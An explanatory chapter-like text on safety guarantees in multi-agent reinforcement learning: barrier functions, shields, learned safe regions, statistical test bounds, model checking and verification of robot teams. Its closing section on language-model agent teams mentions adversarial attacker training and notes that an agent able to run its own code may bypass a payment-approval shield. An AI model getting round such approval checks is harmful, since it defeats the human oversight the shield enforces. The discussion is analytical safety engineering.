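The barrier condition sets only the total braking required of the two robots. With 2.25 m to spare, one robot could do all of it, or each could do half. Robots that can't negotiate at that moment need a rule set in advance, usually an equal split. Each robot can calculate its half from the pair's positions and speeds, without knowing what the other is about to do, and if both do their half, the full condition is met. A robot approaching a wall has to do all the braking itself.

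Splitting the required braking equally between two robots can fail when one can't brake as hard as the other. Suppose a heavy load limits one robot to 0.5 m/s² while the other can brake at 1 m/s². The barrier function then has to use their combined braking of 1.5 m/s². At the edge of the safe region, an equal split requires 0.75 m/s² from each robot, which is more than the loaded one can deliver. Splitting the braking in proportion to each robot's maximum would work, provided each robot has data on the other's load.

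The safe distance also depends on what each robot assumes about the other. Garg and colleagues describe methods that assume the other robot avoids collisions, keeps a constant velocity, or chases the first robot. If robot 2 keeps driving at 1 m/s, robot 1 has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed, which takes 2 m of spare distance instead of 1 m. If robot 2 accelerates towards robot 1 as hard as robot 1 can brake, the closing speed never falls and no distance is enough. A designer who plans for the worst case may therefore find no safe region, and one who relies on cooperation has to make sure that every robot does its part to avoid collisions.

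With three or more robots, each pair has its own condition, and these conditions can conflict. For example, a robot in the middle of a line may have to brake for the one ahead and speed up for the one behind. A function that is valid for every pair therefore does not guarantee the group's safety. One remedy is for any robot without a permitted action to brake as hard as it can. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, this kept almost all robots safe, but few reached their goals. They suspect that the remaining collisions came from the time between updates, which the method's safety proof does not cover.

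### Deadlock

Now suppose the aisle is too narrow to pass and each robot's goal lies behind the other. Both robots brake and stop 0.6 m apart. Their policies keep outputting commands to drive forward, and the filter keeps reducing these to standing still. The filter would allow a robot to reverse, but standing still is closer to the policy's command, so the robots stay safe but never make their deliveries.

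The barrier condition only rules out collisions, so robots that block each other need another way to get moving again. A priority rule could determine which robot backs out, or a planner could reroute one of them. The learned policy could also learn to reverse if it trains with the filter in place, since a blocked robot receives no reward.

When Zhang and colleagues put more robots into the same space, fewer of the robots using their method reached their goals, which they attribute to deadlocks that the method's simple goal-seeking controller could not resolve. In the same tests, nearly all the robots trained with InforMARL, the penalty method from the earlier comparisons, reached their goals, but far more of them collided on the way.

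### Backup controllers

A barrier function has to be valid throughout a region, which makes it hard to find for complicated robots. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) checks only the state the robots are about to enter. The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre, which in the paper's experiments is to brake as hard as possible and then stand still. A state is recoverable if this manoeuvre would bring every robot to rest without a collision. Before each step, a computer simulates the learned joint action and then the backup manoeuvre. The robots take the learned action only if it leads to a recoverable state.

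In the aisle example, suppose the robots have 1.2 m to spare and decide every 0.1 seconds. Another step at full speed leaves them 1 m, which is just enough to stop, so the shield allows it. A second step would leave 0.8 m, so the shield makes them brake instead. The recoverable states here are the same as those where $h \ge 0$, but the designer only had to write a braking controller and a simulator.

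The safety proof assumes that the robots start in a recoverable state, then works step by step. The shield accepts an action only after checking that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects every other option, all the robots follow the backup manoeuvre, which is known to be safe from their current state. Like an ordinary shield's guarantee, this one holds for any learned policy.

With several robots, the simplest version makes all of them brake whenever one is in danger. MAMPS is designed to stop as few as possible. It starts with every robot following its learned policy and makes only those that would not recover brake instead. Then it checks again, because a robot that brakes may be in the way of one behind it. In one example, the middle robot of three brakes for an obstacle, the robot to its right then has to brake for the middle one, and the left robot drives on. If switching more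 robots doesn't help, all of them brake. This takes at most $n+1$ checks for $n$ robots, whereas trying every combination could take $2^n$.

The proof assumes that the simulator predicts the motion exactly, with no randomness. It also covers positions only at each time step, so the safety margin must allow for movement between steps. The simulation must be long enough for every robot to stop. In the experiments it ran for 120 steps of 0.025 seconds, or 3 seconds, which is just enough to brake from the top speed of 3 at a rate of 1. Garg and colleagues point out that the method also needs a central computer, which may limit the size of the team. They describe a distributed alternative in which robots trade safety margins with their neighbours, but it applies only to linear models of motion with bounded disturbances.

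Zhang, Bastani and Kumar tested three or four robots with three or four obstacles, and averaged the results over 500 episodes. Although the robots had trained with a penalty for collisions, with four robots and four obstacles a robot without MAMPS got through an episode without a collision less than half the time. With MAMPS, every robot was safe in every episode.

With the shield, three robots reached their goals almost as often as without it. Four robots reached theirs much less often than without it, probably because they had to brake for each other more. The comparison somewhat understates the shield's performance, since an unshielded robot could collide and still get credit for reaching its goal. The policies had also trained without the shield, so they could not learn routes that would avoid triggering it. MAMPS did far better than making every robot brake at once, often by a factor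 of ten.

### Learning where the robots can stay safe

Barrier functions and backup controllers both keep the robots in states from which they can remain safe. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024), the agents learn which states these are. The method requires safety in every state the agents visit, which is stricter than limiting expected cost.

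Let $m(x)$ be a safety margin, such as the spare distance, which is negative when there is a violation. If the agents follow a joint policy $\pi$ from state $x$, the value of that state is the smallest discounted margin on the way:

$$V^\pi(x) = \min_t \; \gamma^{\,t+1}\, m(x_t).$$

Discounting shrinks the values of distant violations but leaves them negative, so $V^\pi(x)$ is negative exactly when following $\pi$ from $x$ leads to a violation. The other states form the feasible region, which plays the same role as the winning region of a shield.

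Each agent learns two policies. It trains its safety policy to raise $V$, which enlarges the feasible region. It trains its task policy to earn reward inside that region, using only actions that keep the team there. Outside the region, the task policy is the same as the safety policy. The agents update one after another, so ten robots with five moves each compare only 50 options in each state.

Updating one agent's safety policy at a time can miss safe states. Suppose two robots carry a shelf towards a pillar and can get past only if both turn the same way at once. If one turned alone, they would drop the shelf immediately. Changing only one robot's policy therefore doesn't help, so the method may classify the state as unsafe even though the robots could avoid the pillar by turning together. This error makes the robots too cautious but doesn't put them in danger.

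The task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, as defined earlier for cost limits, but here the limit is the feasible region. As with coordinate ascent, this may not be the best equilibrium. At the crossing, robot 2 may go first even if robot 1 has the urgent parcel, because neither robot can safely raise the team's return by changing its policy alone.

That proof covers a method that calculates $V$ exactly for a known, deterministic system. For complex robots, Li and Azizan propose MADAC, which estimates $V$ with neural networks. MADAC can't list the safe actions, so it discourages unsafe ones with a Lagrange multiplier. A policy trained with MADAC can therefore leave the feasible region.

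The formula also makes the network's task difficult. On a run that stays safe forever, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0, however large its margin. A state with a violation far ahead also has a value very close to 0. A tiny error by the network can therefore make a safe state look unsafe, or the reverse. Li and Azizan mention a common variant that adds a share of the current margin. This moves the values of safe states away from zero, but it can also give a positive value to a state with a violation ahead.

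The tests of MADAC used three simulated walking or running robots, with the joints of each body divided among two to four agents and limits on quantities such as speed and height. Across five training runs in each of six settings, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and a multiplier method, with no more violations than either by the end of training. But early in training, it broke the speed limit heavily on the simplest robot while that robot was learning to run. Because the agents were parts of one body, these results provide little evidence about separate robots that must avoid each other.

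*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) tackles a problem that arises when the cost limit is zero. No team can have fewer than zero violations, so a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, and training can become unstable. The method, Def-MARL, sets a budget $z$ for the task cost $L(\pi)$ instead. If $M(\pi)$ is positive whenever there is a violation, the problem becomes

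$$\min_z \; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{L(\pi) - z,\; M(\pi)\} \le 0.$$

The goal is to find the smallest budget that some safe policy can keep to. Mathematicians call this the epigraph form. The agents always work on whichever of the two terms is larger, so no penalty weight grows without limit.

A theorem shows that each agent can solve its part of this problem separately after central training. Def-MARL satisfied the safety constraints and had the best overall performance across eight tasks in two simulators. It also controlled real Crazyflie drones, a type of small quadcopter. In one task, two drones kept a moving target in view, each taking over when the target was on its side. The evidence that the trained networks avoid violations comes from these tests, because the theorem is about dividing the problem between agents.

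### Learned barrier functions for large teams

A barrier function for the whole team would have to take every robot's state as input and be retrained whenever a robot joined. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) instead trains a neural network that takes only a robot's surroundings as input. The paper's safety theorem applies to a given set of agents, and GCBF+ extends it to teams of any size.

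Every robot in GCBF+ uses the same function $h$, which depends on the neighbours and obstacles within the robot's sensing range. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of that range, so $h$ doesn't jump when robots enter or leave it. If the barrier condition holds for every robot in every possible neighbourhood, no robots collide, whether there are eight or a thousand. All the robots have to follow the method, because each robot's value of $h$ also changes when its neighbours move.

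The network learns from simulated runs without a reward. A state counts as safe if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 steps (about one second), and as unsafe if there is already a collision. Training pushes $h$ above zero in the safe states and below zero in the unsafe ones, and penalises breaches of the barrier condition. A second network learns to imitate the safety filter, so the robots don't have to solve a joint optimisation problem while they move.

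With a shorter horizon, training may count a state as safe even though the robots can no longer stop in time. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the horizon to four steps, more robots collided. With 64 steps, no robots collided and 98% reached their goals.

They trained the networks with eight robots and then tested them in much larger teams and on real drones:

| Test | Robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
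| Simulation without obstacles | 1,024 | Over 80% of robots never collided |
| Simulation with 128 obstacles | 1,024 | Over 98% never collided and reached their goals |
| Drones swapping places | 6 | No collisions in 32 trials |
| Drones swapping places around fixed obstacles | 6 | Success in all 8 trials |

The simulation with obstacles had the better result because it was less crowded. In two dimensions, the robots had 16 times as much floor space as in the main tests without obstacles. These percentages are shares of robots, not of runs, so with 1,024 robots, a safety rate of 80% means that about 200 collide in an average run. On a simulated Crazyflie, which is harder to control, GCBF+ had a success rate 45 percentage points higher than InforMARL.

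The drones also avoided an obstacle that a person moved around by hand, and landed on four moving ground robots. A tracking system supplied the drones' positions and a computer simulated their readings of the obstacles, so the drones did not have to sense their surroundings. No collisions occurred in 32 trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9% per trial.

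The theorem doesn't rule out the collisions in the simulations, because it applies only if $h$ satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, and training checks the condition only in sampled states. With the dimensions used in the two-dimensional tests, about 90 robots could fit within one robot's sensing range without touching, but no robot ever had more than seven others around it during training. The network therefore has to extrapolate $h$ to denser crowds. The second network may also imitate the safety filter imperfectly.

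Garg and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. They say that learned certificates provide a guarantee in theory but not in practice, while shields provide one in both. A practical guarantee for learned certificates would require a proof that the trained network satisfies the barrier condition in every state. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, for their method, because verifying a neural network is NP-complete.

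## Checking the trained agents and judging a claimed guarantee

Whoever approves a robot team for use usually receives the trained networks, a test report and perhaps a proof. The proof may cover a plan, a shield or a simplified model of the networks, so the approver has to work out how much of the proof applies to the delivered system.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the warehouse robots complete $n$ independent test runs without a collision. If each run fails with probability $p$, a record this clean has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability drops to 5%:

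$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for medical trials without adverse events. The formula gives the earlier bound of 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. At 200 runs a day, that bound would still allow a collision about every two days. Supporting a limit of one failure in a million runs requires about three million clean runs, which would take one pair of robots 57 years at ten minutes per run.

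Self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A simulator can produce millions of runs quickly, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

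A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. Engineers normally fix the fault and retrain the robots, which creates a new policy and restarts the count. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes is also misleading. A policy that fails in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 runs, so among 20 such policies there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The chosen policy therefore needs fresh test runs.

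The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. A thousand runs from the same starting positions may be little more than one run repeated, and they don't test how the agents behave with a new partner or on a new floor plan. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. The same questions apply to robot tests. Five-minute runs, for instance, won't show what happens when batteries run low after an hour.

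### Model checking a plan for the team

Model checking covers every reachable state of a model, including those that tests would rarely reach. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, apply it to teams of neural-network agents. Their method builds on the same single-agent work as the nuclear-plant study. In their test, three simulated agents collect six flags in a building and head for a goal, while cameras may catch them. The probability of being caught must be below 0.15 for agent 1 and below 0.3 for each of the other two. All three must reach the goal with probability at least 0.8.

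The method has five steps:

1. The designer chooses labels for the facts that matter, such as which room each agent is in and which flags are left.
2. An algorithm groups states with the same labels. It splits a group if some of its states allow a move to another group that the rest can't match. The final groups become the states of a smaller, abstract game, in which one move can stand for many real steps.
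3. The designer makes two copies of this game, one with the highest detection probabilities for checking safety and one with the lowest for checking performance.
4. A program generates joint plans, and the model checker Storm tests each plan against the requirements.
5. The agents train under a shield that blocks any action that departs from the chosen plan. A blocked agent stays where it is and receives a penalty of 1.

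El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that certain PCTL formulas hold in the full game if they hold in the abstract one. The proof covers formulas such as "never enter an unsafe state". It excludes formulas about the next step or a deadline, such as "reach the exit within ten steps", because an abstract move doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps in the full game.

The shield is less strict than the plan, so it can allow collisions. Suppose one joint move in the plan takes robot 1 out of a crossing and robot 2 into it. The shield lets each robot finish its part at its own pace, so robot 2 could enter before robot 1 has left. As El Mqirmi and colleagues define it, the shield prevents this if "both in the crossing" has its own label, but not if the two positions only have separate labels.

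Of 1,000 generated plans, only one met all the requirements. Under that plan, the worst-case probability that agent 2 would be caught was 0.297, just under the limit. The researchers trained the agents on this plan five times and evaluated each result over 10,000 runs. The cameras never caught agent 1. On average, they caught agent 2 in 12% of runs and agent 3 in 5%, and all three agents reached the goal in 84%. When agents trained without the shield, 61% of training episodes reached what the paper calls an unsafe state, meaning that an agent left the plan, not that a camera caught it.

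El Mqirmi and colleagues switch the shield off after training because they expect the agents to have learned the plan, but their proof does not show that the agents have. They suggest that after a camera caught one agent, the others may not have known the rest of the plan, because agents were caught too rarely in training. The deployed agents may therefore depart from the plan when something goes wrong. Leaving the shield on would prevent this. The method also applies only to teams whose agents share a goal.

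### Why larger teams are harder to check

If each of $n$ agents can be in $m$ situations and the shared surroundings can be in $k$, the team has

$$k \cdot m^n$$

joint states. The flag game has about 15,000 states with one agent and 820 million with three. These numbers fit $m = 234$ situations per agent and $k = 2^6 = 64$ combinations of collected flags, since $64 \times 234 \approx 15{,}000$ and $64 \times 234^3 \approx 820$ million. A fourth agent would raise the total to about 190 billion.

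Grouping states reduces $m$ but leaves the exponent unchanged. If each robot can be in one of six rooms, three robots have 216 combinations of positions and ten have about 60 million. Checking a few robots at a time avoids this growth, but the designer must then show that the guarantee holds for the whole team.

### Checking the trained networks

A verifier can also examine a network directly. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the most mature approach, which checks one decision at a time. For example, it tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading that could occur with an obstacle straight ahead, allowing for some noise. Such a proof does not cover where a sequence of decisions leads. Other methods follow the network and its environment over many steps, but their estimates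 become more conservative as the number of steps grows.

The survey lists multi-agent verification as an open challenge. It proposes failing a cooperative team if any agent's network can produce an unsafe output, so that each network can be checked separately. This doesn't work for the warehouse crossing, where "go" is unsafe only if the other robot also goes. A checker that treats "go" as unsafe rejects the safe policy in which robot 1 goes and robot 2 yields, while one that treats it as safe accepts two robots that both go. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough. The contracts described earlier give one sufficient condition. The team is safe if every network stays within its mask and every combination of allowed actions is safe.

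Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, check a simpler copy of the networks. Their simulated drones exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. For each drone, they train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to imitate the network. They then translate the trees into a model for PRISM. To keep the model small, they check two drones at a time and represent the others by behaviour recorded in simulation. The probability of any collision is at most the sum over all pairs:

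$$\Pr[\text{any collision}] \le \sum_{i<j} \Pr[i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}].$$

| Drones | Pairs | States | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

With five drones, 16 of 18 requirements held, including all five safety requirements. The collision probability in the model was 0.3% per episode, below the 1% limit.

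The proof of this result does not cover the networks. The trees choose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, so each drone's tree and network disagree about four times in a full episode of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound on the effect, but it puts the collision probability at up to more than 4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. The trees did slightly worse than the networks on all six requirements compared, which is reassuring. But collisions in about 20 of 10,000 episodes already support a limit of 1% without model checking. The model is more useful for questions that those episodes leave open, such as what happens if the drones start close together.

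Farooq and Iqbal's allowance for error is also too optimistic. They estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair and write that seven drones would still be well below the 1% limit in the worst case. But seven drones form 21 pairs, and an error of 0.08 points for each pair adds up to 1.68 points, which exceeds the limit before counting any predicted collisions.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

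A usable guarantee states the form of the specification, a number and a period, such as "at most 1% of 200-step runs contain a collision". A combined score can hide safety failures. Farooq and Iqbal's "88.9% property satisfaction" mixes safety with performance. Both failed requirements concerned performance, but a broken collision limit could produce the same score. An average cost or a share of safe robots can also hide how many runs contain an accident.

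The developer should be able to say whether the guarantee covers training, deployment or both, and to point to the component that enforces it in the delivered system. It's a bad sign if the guarantee relied on a shield that is no longer in the system, or if the proof covers only an average over training rounds.

Judging a guarantee requires knowing which model the proof uses and how the developers validated it. An ordinary shield needs a model that contains every possible transition, so a single logged transition that the model excludes shows that the model is wrong. In the earlier braking example, a robot four cells from an obstacle at speed 3 could stop in time. If its wheels slip for one step, it ends up one cell away at speed 3 and will crash. A model without wheel slip would have classified the starting state as safe. Comparing the model only with the simulator it was built from is a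 bad sign, because both could leave out wheel slip. Starting conditions also matter. Farooq and Iqbal assume that the drones start at random positions, whereas warehouse robots may all leave their chargers side by side.

A the safety guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions about the other agents are true. Assuming that every robot runs the claimant's software is unreliable in a building that two firms share, because either firm can replace or retrain its robots. This brings back the earlier problem of partners that trained separately. Faults can also break a contract. If robot 2's contract requires it to yield and its brakes fail, robot 1 may already be in the crossing, and it is then too late for stricter rules to help. To cover one faulty robot, a designer has to allow only actions that remain safe whichever robot breaks its contract, which leaves fewer actions, and in some buildings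 none.

A firm may also break a promise deliberately, for instance by making its robot go first because it expects the other robot to brake. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, show how to state assumptions about a hostile agent explicitly. They model a computer network in which an attacker and a defender take turns. One formula defines what must never happen, and another what the attacker can do. An algorithm then finds the states from which the defender can stay safe against every attack the second formula allows.

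Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker can only enlarge this safe region or leave it unchanged. A developer whose proof fails can therefore make it succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. The approver should ask which capabilities the developer ruled out, and whether the proof still holds if the attacker regains one of them. A system can also pass and still work poorly under attack. Two network layouts passed, but on average 80.7% of machines stayed clean in one and only 22.7% in the other. The method assumes that both sides see everything and that nothing happens at random, so it would need to be extended for robots.

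A safety guarantee should cover what happens when no safe action exists. A proof that assumes the robot starts in a safe region doesn't apply once a person pushes it out of that region. It isn't adequate to claim that this can't happen, or to rely on a filter that returns an error while the motors carry out the last command. The robot needs a fallback, such as braking fully and raising an alarm, and the developers should have tested that fallback from states outside the safe region. Stopping can also create a hazard, for example if the robot blocks a fire exit.

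### Hazards that arise only between agents

The specification itself may omit a hazard. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, study hazards that appear only when agents interact. If $F(\pi)$ is true when behaviour $\pi$ meets the specification, they call a property emergent when

$$F(\pi) \ne F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_n),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". In words, the team gets a different verdict from the one that its members' separate verdicts imply.

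In their example, two agents start in adjoining rooms and each has a target in the other's room. The researchers train them separately, and each learns the shortest path through the only doorway. When run together, the agents reach the doorway at the same moment and block each other until the run ends. They would still pass a specification that only forbids collisions.

Altmann and colleagues fix this by sending one agent on a detour that adds two steps to its path. Both agents then reach their targets, after 13 steps on average, although training succeeded in only six of ten attempts. The fix relies on timing, so if the other agent started two steps late, the two would probably meet at the doorway again. A rule about who goes first would be more robust. The tests used small grids, so they show that such hazards exist but not how common they are.

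A specification in which every requirement mentions only one agent is likely to miss hazards of this kind. The approver can list everything that two robots might need at once, such as doorways, chargers and lifts, and ask what happens in each case. Requirements that mention two agents also need checking. For example, Farooq and Iqbal count a collision when two drones occupy the same cell. This definition leaves out two drones that swap neighbouring cells at the same moment, although real drones would hit each other.

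### Teams of language-model agents

Some teams consist of language models that message each other and call tools (programs that might search files, send emails or run code). Several conditions behind the earlier guarantees fail for these teams. One problem is the number of possible states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token messages, and an agent's actions may depend on the whole conversation. Marzari and colleagues add that the transformer networks behind language models don't fit the mathematical assumptions of many verification tools.

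The specification is also hard to write. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a single model's choice of words as a decision problem with constraints, like the cost limits described earlier. Its method learns the constraints from data because harm in language depends on context and is difficult to define by hand. A proof that a model obeys learned constraints would not show that they are the right constraints.

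Here too, a team of safe agents can be unsafe. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that teams of cooperative agents can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model. It attributes this to agents keeping to their own roles, so that none of them looks after the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety and have a coordinating agent write a safety specification. In experiments, this brought teams' behaviour back towards that of a single agent, but the result doesn't bound how often teams cause harm.

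Researchers have also begun to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to train language models for safety. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other over several turns. Such an attacker can expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but even when it stops finding any, the defender may still be vulnerable to attacks the attacker never learned to try.

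Shields can still enforce narrow rules about tool calls. A company could require that no agent makes a payment before a manager approves it:

$$\neg \mathit{pay}\; \mathsf{W}\; \mathit{approved}.$$

This rule has the same form as the one that kept a robot out of the crossing until it was clear, and a program can check it without interpreting the agents' messages. The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through that program and the agents can't forge the approval. An agent that can run its own code may find a way to pay that bypasses the program.
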